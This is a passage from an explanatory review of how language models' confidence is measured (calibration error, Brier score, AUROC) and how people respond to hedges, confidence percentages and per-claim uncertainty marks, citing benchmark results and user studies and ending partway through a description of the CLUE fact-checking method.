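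Classifiers of this kind often do worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, take this as a sign that the model often lacks the information needed to tell truth from error. Others think the information is there and that better classifiers will find it. Yona and colleagues doubt this for the huge number of rarely mentioned facts. Their view is plausible for facts that barely appeared in the training data, but a badly trained classifier would also do worse on unfamiliar questions, so it is still unclear who is right.

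### Measuring calibration

Whichever method produces the confidences, checking them requires a set of questions with known answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten bands of equal width. For each group they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

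ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, a is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and c is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them at 90% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error, which weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

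The Brier score skips the grouping and compares each confidence with what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

p is the confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The 100 answers contribute to the score as follows.

| Answers | Each contributes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 48 right at 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 12 wrong at 90% | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 9.72 |
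| 24 right at 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 3.84 |
| 16 wrong at 60% | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 5.76 |

The total is 19.8, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.198. Almost half of it comes from the 12 confident mistakes.

A model cannot improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% confidence gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 90% gives 0.17. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

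#### Why zero calibration error is not enough

Another model might also get 72 of the 100 answers right but attach 72% confidence to every one. Like the assistant that gave 70% every time, it would have a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.2016, slightly worse than the overconfident model's 0.198, and its confidence scores would not help the user choose which answers to check. With the overconfident model, a user who has time to check 40 answers can choose the ones given at 60% and catch 16 of the 28 mistakes. Forty answers picked at random would contain about 11 mistakes.

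The constant model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the constant model and about 0.62 for the overconfident one.

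The Brier score reflects both qualities. The constant model scores 0.2016. Sorting the answers into groups that are right 80% and 60% of the time lowers the score by 0.0096, and claiming 90% confidence for the group that is right 80% of the time raises it by 0.006, for a total of 0.198. If the model relabelled its 90% answers as 80%, it would keep the benefit of the sorting and score 0.192 without changing any answer.

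Another weakness of calibration error is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose 30 of the 40 answers at 60% were right instead of 24. The model would then be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, with a calibration error of 0.12. But if a researcher put all 100 answers in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 78%, and the error would be zero. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure partly for this reason.

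### Comparing the methods

No method is best in every setting. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 variants of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers and then by hedging words, which the researchers converted into probabilities using people's ratings. Confidence stated as a number was the worst calibrated. When they tested some of the models without answer options, token probabilities had a higher calibration error than hedging words (0.537 against 0.490), though both figures are very poor. This second result is closer to ordinary use, because people mostly ask chatbots open questions.

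The models were also better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French, where the difference was too small to be reliable. The difference persisted after the researchers allowed for the models' higher accuracy in English, so a calibration figure measured in English may not hold in other languages.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used only open questions. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement between its replies did (an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.73), but it was slightly worse calibrated. For the open model Qwen3-235B, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53, close to chance, while agreement reached 0.75. Agreement was the best method on average, but the user pays for every extra reply.

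The methods can also disagree about the same text. Gani and colleagues applied three of them to the reasoning of the open model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions of which it answered 11% correctly. Its average confidence in its reasoning steps was 0.82 by a method based partly on activations, 0.70 by agreement and 0.61 by token probabilities. These figures are not directly comparable with the 11%, since a chain of reasoning can contain sound steps and still end in a wrong answer. Each method also has its own scale; the token method divides its raw score by eight and caps the result at one. Still, a developer who displayed one of these figures as "the model's confidence" would be choosing arbitrarily. It would be safer to test the methods on questions like those users will ask and then adjust the scale until 80% confidence corresponds to being right 80% of the time.

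### How well calibrated current models are

The *ConfidenceBench* results from July 2026 give the most direct comparison of models' stated confidence. The 200 private questions fall into four types: physical puzzles, exact calculations, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. Selected results follow, ordered by Brier score.

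| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

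For the best models, confidence and accuracy differed by about seven percentage points on average, which is close enough to be useful. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 34 points, and nearly all its confidence estimates were either close to 25% or above 80%. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and giving 25% confidence each time. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration among these models. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as accurate as GPT-5 but had twice the calibration error.

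More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to 0.117 with the standard amount. With the most reasoning it scored 0.121, but that difference from the standard setting is within the variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable questions, the better models gave about 25% confidence but guessed right more often, which suggests that the wrong options were easier to rule out than the question-writer intended.

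The mix of questions probably inflates the models' scores. The calculations are easy for most models, and the unknowable questions are obviously unknowable, so a model can earn much of its score by recognising the type of question. The human comparison is based on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

Measured calibration is much worse on harder questions. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.43 for GPT-5's stated confidence and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4's, compared with 0.07 and 0.17 in *ConfidenceBench*. The tests differ in several ways, since Tao and colleagues used open questions and left out cases where the model declined to answer. But SimpleQA is also full of obscure facts, where overconfidence does the most damage, and GPT-5-mini got only about one in five right. A calibration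 figure therefore applies to a kind of question as much as to a model. GPT-5 could be well calibrated on arithmetic but not on local history.

#### Newer models and the choice to answer

*ConfidenceBench* tested models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. For these newer models, the most widely available results concern whether they abstain when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores answers to factual questions by subtracting the percentage that are wrong from the percentage that are right, with no penalty for abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were abstentions or partial answers. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

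Artificial Analysis calls that last measure the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is third at 8%. A model that knows little can get a low rate by abstaining most of the time, so the rate is only useful alongside accuracy.

Developers report similar tests. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, out of a maximum of 1, on the public AA-Omniscience questions. That was slightly below the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Users who check every answer might prefer it, but Mythos 5 would be better for those who check none. The test grades each reply only as correct, incorrect or an abstention, so it doesn't measure whether answers that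 either model gave with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time.

#### The cost of avoiding errors

A model that could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones could withhold only the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published tests on factual questions and found that AUROC, a measure of this separation, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The share of correct answers withheld was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

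Several of the reviewed tests used GPT-4 and other models from the same period, so newer models may do better than this range suggests. The trade-off remains for any model whose confidence scores don't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, however well calibrated those scores are.

### Whether hedging words match internal confidence

Most chatbot replies contain no percentage, so users have to judge the model's confidence from words such as "probably" and "I think". One test of these words is calibration, as with numbers, which checks whether answers with "probably" are right about as often as the word implies. The other is faithfulness, which checks whether the wording matches the model's own confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right.

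Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between the decisiveness of each claim in a reply and the model's confidence in it. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, which they estimated. To estimate confidence, they asked the question 20 more times and used the share of answers that did not contradict the claim. If eight of 20 new answers contradict "injuries fell by a third", the model's confidence is 0.6. Stating the claim flatly has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, adding it raises faithfulness to 0.9.

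The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models. Faithfulness, or how well a model's wording matches its confidence, was averaged evenly over all levels of confidence to make the models comparable, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because none hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. Telling them to express doubt raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. But the hedges often appeared on claims the model repeated consistently rather than on those it kept changing.

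#### Newer results

Current models hedge when told to, and for some this makes their wording a better guide to whether their answers are correct. In tests by Tao and colleagues, instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain reduced the calibration error of its wording on SimpleQA from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. With this instruction, the model's wording was a far better guide than the confidence it stated in numbers. The instruction made almost no difference for GPT-5. These tests compared the models' wording with whether their answers were correct, so they assess calibration but not faithfulness.

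A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way. If it always used "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 80%, a developer could convert the word to that number. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, again judged by agreement among repeated answers, and used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 when the new questions came from the same set and by 0.26 when they came from another. Averages taken from medical questions could therefore be badly wrong for legal ones.

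Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. However, its internal confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, which makes small errors easy to achieve and gives a reader little reason to distinguish "possibly" from "probably".

For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. The models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly stable order across question sets, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without it, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 would mean an identical order.

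The problem persists in reasoning models. Gani and colleagues compared the wording of reasoning steps with internal confidence in seven models. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of its mathematics olympiad problems right and 6% of its questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but the average decisiveness of its reasoning fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Reasoning training alone did not make models' wording match their internal confidence better than in comparable models without it, and instructions that had helped ordinary models mostly failed. Tao and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved GPT-5's hedges, but they measured the hedges in its final answers against the facts, not against its internal confidence.

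In 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that faithful wording is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. A faithful model only has to match its words to its own confidence, and all the information about that confidence is inside the model. This is a good reason to expect progress, although the conflicting estimates for QwQ-32B show that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure confidence. A faithful model can still be wrong. If an assistant gave the mayor's figure in all 20 repeated answers, stating it without a hedge would be faithful, even if the hospital records later proved the figure wrong.

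## How people read a stated confidence

Even when a model's wording matches its confidence, users may misread the wording or ignore it. Designers can also show confidence as a percentage or a label, or mark individual words and claims as doubtful. Researchers have compared how these displays affect users' trust, how often users check an answer, and how often they end up with the right one. Most effects on trust are small. Users' accuracy rarely improves, partly because a warning helps only if they have another way to find the answer.

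### Percentages and labels

The largest experiment is in *When Should I Trust This?*, whose interviews and survey found that people want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults who regularly use AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block in a physics exercise, or the dose of a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

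One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw one of five additions: a label for high or low confidence, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust again.

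People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and people who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. The gap is about a sixth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so whether an answer was correct affected ratings about as much as the stated confidence did.

The average rating under low confidence was above the middle of the scale, which is surprisingly high because a chatbot that is 30% confident is probably wrong. That average covers percentages, labels and phrases, but the difference in ratings between high and low confidence did not vary significantly across these three formats.

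Percentages produced the lowest initial trust, significantly lower than labels or source icons, although most of the young people interviewed for the same study had preferred percentages. The differences were small, and none of the displays differed significantly from showing nothing. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault, because a good display would raise trust in some cases and lower it in others. An overall average cannot show whether this happened, since it combines people who saw 85% with people who saw 30%, and right answers with wrong ones.

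Learning whether the answer was right affected trust far more. Among people who had seen a confidence display, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong, and the differences between types of display disappeared.

Errors reduced trust slightly more when stated with high confidence than with low confidence. Counting right and wrong answers together, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence, and the gap depended to a small but significant extent on whether the answer was wrong. The gap may be partly because people who saw high confidence started with more trust. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should lean towards caution when stating confidence. The evidence for this is thin, and a chatbot that regularly understated its confidence would teach users to ignore its warnings.

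The experiment tested first impressions. Each participant saw one screenshot, could not click on anything and had no decision to make. Daily chatbot users could learn over many answers that "low confidence" usually signals an unreliable answer, but this design could not detect such learning. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot and therefore an interest in how such displays affect trust.

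People trusted the medical answers less than the others, whichever display they saw. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence displays work less well for medical questions, where survey respondents had most wanted them. But the effect of high versus low confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics.

### "I'm not sure, but"

An earlier experiment, in which people had to make decisions, found larger effects. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could use the internet. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose these answers so that exactly half were wrong. In one of the three groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".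 Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems", and the last saw no hedges.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges showed the same pattern, but their effects were too small to be reliable. In an unplanned analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though many still accepted them.

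The researchers distributed the hedges evenly over right and wrong answers, so a hedge gave no clue that an answer was wrong. Checking is a more likely explanation than random rejection, which would have lost people as many right answers as it helped them avoid wrong ones. In the first-person group, people said they had relied on their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Their accuracy was almost the same on both kinds (75.7% and 73.6%), so the hedges may have made them more careful with every answer from this AI.

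The gain would probably be smaller with a better system, because random doubt about a system that is right nine times in ten would mostly apply to correct answers. This AI was wrong half the time, which is why people without it did best. They also took less time per question.

Hedging some answers can also make the rest seem more reliable. In the group with impersonal hedges, people agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones. One participant in the group with first-person hedges assumed the AI was right most of the time when it seemed confident. That assumption was wrong in this experiment, and it would be risky with any model that hedges on the wrong claims.

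People also overstated how much they checked. They said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, but had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources, since one participant wrote that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough to convince them.

#### Choosing the phrase

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used a simulated trivia task, people relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. This rose to 16% for a guess offered with "some uncertainty", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly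 sure" may be chance, but the gap between "maybe" and "completely sure" is clearly too large for that.

These effects are much larger than those in the screenshot experiment. In the trivia task, people had little to judge by except the phrase, whereas the chatbot in the screenshots gave a fluent, detailed answer. A stated confidence probably influences people much less when they can also judge the rest of the reply.

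"I would answer it's" also led 68% to rely on the answer, although the phrase contains no claim about certainty. So adding "fairly sure" to a reply may tell readers little they had not already assumed.

### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's ordinary explanations convey its confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. They used token probabilities to record the model's confidence in each answer. Across the experiments, 301 participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not this confidence score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

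The researchers compared people and models on two measures. The calibration gap is the difference in how far people's estimates and the model's own confidence were from the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Model's own confidence (AUROC) | People reading its explanations (AUROC) |
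|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but almost none of it reached the reader. People also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. To cover all levels of confidence, the researchers included many that were hard for the models, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% and PaLM 2 on 50%. People who expected a chatbot to perform as it usually does would have been too optimistic. The discrimination gap does not have this problem, because expecting too much in general does not affect how well people rank one answer against another.

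People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting the wrong answers. The models are several generations old, but the findings about them have held up fairly well. The models' scores fall within the range Yona and colleagues found in their review of later work.

#### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a statement of confidence alone took about nine.

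As expected, people were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference too small to matter.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to give users the reasons they ask for. An assistant that adds three paragraphs about police and hospital records may make the mayor's claim more believable just because the answer is longer. Steyvers and colleagues think their participants read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. The participants knew little about the subjects, so most of them couldn't check the extra text. A fact-checker who can open the hospital records is better able to do so.

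#### Matching the words to the confidence

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements in which people had happened to see "not sure" with low model confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium confidence or "sure" with high confidence. In this subset, both gaps were considerably smaller than with the models' ordinary explanations.

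Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and the matched wording made no difference to how often they were right. They could tell more often that the AI was probably wrong, but they did not know the right answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

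### What human advisers can get away with

Research on human advice suggests that admitting doubt can hurt an adviser's credibility, depending on how the adviser expresses it. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons report 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they did not mark advisers down for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another.

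Chicago Booth's research summary, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, reports that most participants choosing between two advisers picked the one who expressed uncertainty. The one exception was that people disliked an otherwise confident adviser saying "probably". In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people favoured the adviser's forecast more when it came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value, though not every difference was statistically significant.

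An adviser sounds well informed when they put the chance of rain at 70%, but saying they are "not sure" makes them sound doubtful of their own competence. Similarly, the assistant checking the mayor's claim could report that injuries fell by between 10% and 35%, depending on the records used, or it could write "I'm not sure". The range is more useful and, if people treat AI like a human adviser, it should reduce their trust less.

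There are reasons to doubt that they do. An honest forecaster has to give a probability because nobody can know a future event for certain. But the correct dose of a blood-pressure drug is in reference books, so a chatbot that is 30% confident about it lacks information that is available. The percentages in the screenshot experiment were also about answers that could be looked up, which may help explain why they earned less trust than labels.

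Wording that preserves trust may be worse at preventing overreliance. Kim and colleagues got their clearest results from "I'm not sure, but", the kind of phrase that damages a human adviser's standing. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects. For human speakers, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports that putting a claim in the first person makes it less convincing. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot and a user who needs a reason to check its answers could therefore prefer different phrases.

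### Marks on individual claims

A single confidence figure does not suit a long answer, which may contain nine sound claims and one invented date. People do not always become more cautious when the doubtful parts are marked, although marking them seems an obvious improvement over a single figure.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words coloured a darker red the lower the probability the model had assigned them. Participants could open the linked sources or search the web.

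| What people saw | Accepted right AI answers | Accepted wrong AI answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Score for whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Coloured words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Coloured words significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73% overall. People accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones, so they were no more accurate. They may have agreed more because most of the text had little or no red on it and looked approved by comparison. Some participants used the colours to decide where to check, while others found them distracting.

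By contrast, people who saw the reasoning diagram opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw only the answer, and searched the web for 25% compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people examined the diagram instead of outside sources, and warn against this because the diagram comes from the same system as the answer. However, the diagram group did about as well as the others with fewer checks, so checking seems to have helped little on these questions. One participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence got half of them wrong.

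None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. They also differed in both level of detail and how the system calculated uncertainty, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The scores for the whole answer and the reasoning steps came from the model's written output, whereas the colours came from token probabilities. The researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores to imitate current products, and better scores might have led to better decisions.

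The results look less favourable than those of Kim and colleagues, who used the same kind of question. This may be partly because people had become more sceptical. When the AI showed no doubt, participants in the newer study agreed with it 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the older one. Many said they already knew that chatbots make mistakes. The newer study also required participants to have at least an undergraduate degree and put a search tool next to each question, either of which could have encouraged them to check the AI's answers.

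#### Choosing what to check

Marks may be more useful when people have limited time to check many claims. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this situation, which lists the most doubtful parts of a long answer in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. The researchers compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each of 18 participants used both, on different texts about people, historical events or science. They had to prepare a text for a teammate and could check only five items.

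With the sentence labels, participants wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and rated the mental effort at 3.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6, and independent raters gave better marks to their final notes to the teammate. Participants correctly judged whether the checked items were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference could be chance.

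U-Lens saved effort mainly by giving people a short list. Participants complained that the sentence labels marked too much and did not make clear what the doubt was about. One asked of a low-confidence label, "what exactly are you questioning?" Thirteen people said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would have taken for granted, such as a person's birthplace. However, they followed its main suggestion for how to check in only 48% of cases.

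The short list also has a drawback. One participant said there was "no way" they would check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and six worried about reading in fragments or losing sight of the whole text. If the system fails to mark a serious error, a reader who relies on the marks will probably miss it. The count of wasted checks does not include such misses, because it covers only the items people chose to check. The study also included only people aged 18 to 26, and because U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, it cannot show which feature helped most.

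### Questions in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs that people check chatbot answers in everyday use, when nobody tells them to. They analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and users' next messages from two public collections of conversations. A language model sorted the users' messages. Those that asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", counted as checking, and those that disputed the answer or proposed a correction counted as challenging. Users who carried on without doing either counted as accepting the answer.

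Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs in which they were responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Hedging made only a small difference. After adjusting for topic, answer length and model, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher when the answer contained uncertain language, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher.

The pattern was clearer in technical help. Uncertain language was associated with 8% more checks relative to acceptances but 14% fewer challenges. A hedge about why a program keeps crashing may lead the user to ask a follow-up question instead of objecting. If so, the wording changes how people express their doubts as well as how many doubts they have.

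The data cannot show that the hedges caused these replies, because a chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, which also give users more reason to ask again. Biswas and Lin also could not see whether users opened a link or searched elsewhere, so they would have counted someone who verified an answer in another window as accepting it. The weak association is still informative because these people were pursuing their own goals rather than answering a researcher's questions. The topic and the stage of the conversation predicted their replies better than the features of the answer did, but neither set of factors predicted them well.

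The conversations also contained many appeals to evidence that users could not easily check. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or another authority, while only 1.3% included a web address. The 32% figure is too high, because only about two thirds of the mentions in a small sample were genuine. The saved records had also lost some links that users may have seen. Even so, phrases such as "studies show" seem far more common than sources a reader can open. Stating confidence as "reliable sources agree" could make this worse.

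### When doubt improves decisions

An assistant that casts doubt on everything will reduce overreliance, because people will accept fewer wrong answers, but they will also reject correct ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer had both effects.

Whether a hedge helps depends on how people respond to it. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It hedges on 30 answers, of which 18 are right and 12 are wrong. Of the 70 answers it doesn't hedge, 62 are right.

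- If users accept every answer, they get 80 right.
- If they reject every hedged answer and choose the opposite, they get 74 right, because they avoid 12 errors but throw away 18 correct answers.
- If they check the hedged answers with a source that is right 90% of the time, they get 89 right.

The hedges are fairly informative, since they mark 12 of the 20 errors. But the hedged answers are still right 60% of the time, so rejecting them all would discard more right answers than wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting an answer without further information helps only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. Checking can help even when the answer is much more likely right than wrong, if the source is good and the check takes little effort.

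This helps explain why the experiments reached different results. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people could search the web, and the AI was wrong often enough that extra scepticism was worthwhile. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had no better source and did worse than the model when they overruled it. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants could search but often failed to find or recognise the right answer, so a warning could help them little. For such questions, an expert or a better source may be more useful than another way of showing doubt.

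In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. Those tests need to include both correct and wrong answers. They should also let people check answers as they normally would, since the same "60% confident" can lead one user to a better source and another to the wrong conclusion.

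## Explaining why the model is unsure

A user who sees "60% confident" has a reason to check the answer but doesn't know where to start. The fact-checker who wanted to read "70% sure because" was asking for the reasons behind the number. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that finds where a claim and its evidence agree or conflict and has a language model explain how this affects its confidence. CLUE's explanations match the model's uncertainty slightly better than those the model writes without it. In a test with users, however, they led to no better decisions than ordinary explanations of the verdict.

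### How CLUE writes a reason for doubt

CLUE works in three steps. Suppose it has to check the mayor's claim that the new speed limit cut road injuries by a third, using the police and hospital records as evidence.

CLUE first measures how unsure the model is. The model reads the claim and both documents and gives a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is the formula for semantic entropy with verdicts in place of groups of replies. If the model gives 55% to "supports", 30% to "refutes" and 15% to "neutral", the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.10 that occurs when all three verdicts are equally likely. With probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, it would be only 0.23.

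The second step is to find the passages that matter. Language models contain components called attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the others. CLUE picks the head in the final layer that matters most for the verdict. It records how strongly this head links words in the claim to words in each document, and words in one document to words in the other. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words in a group form a phrase. CLUE ranks pairs of phrases by how strongly they are linked, and a second model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. For the mayor's claim, the top pairs might be these.

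| First phrase | Second phrase | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "by a third" (claim) | "fell 35%" (police) | agree |
| "by a third" (claim) | "fell 10%" (hospital) | disagree |
| "fell 35%" (police) | "fell 10%" (hospital) | disagree |

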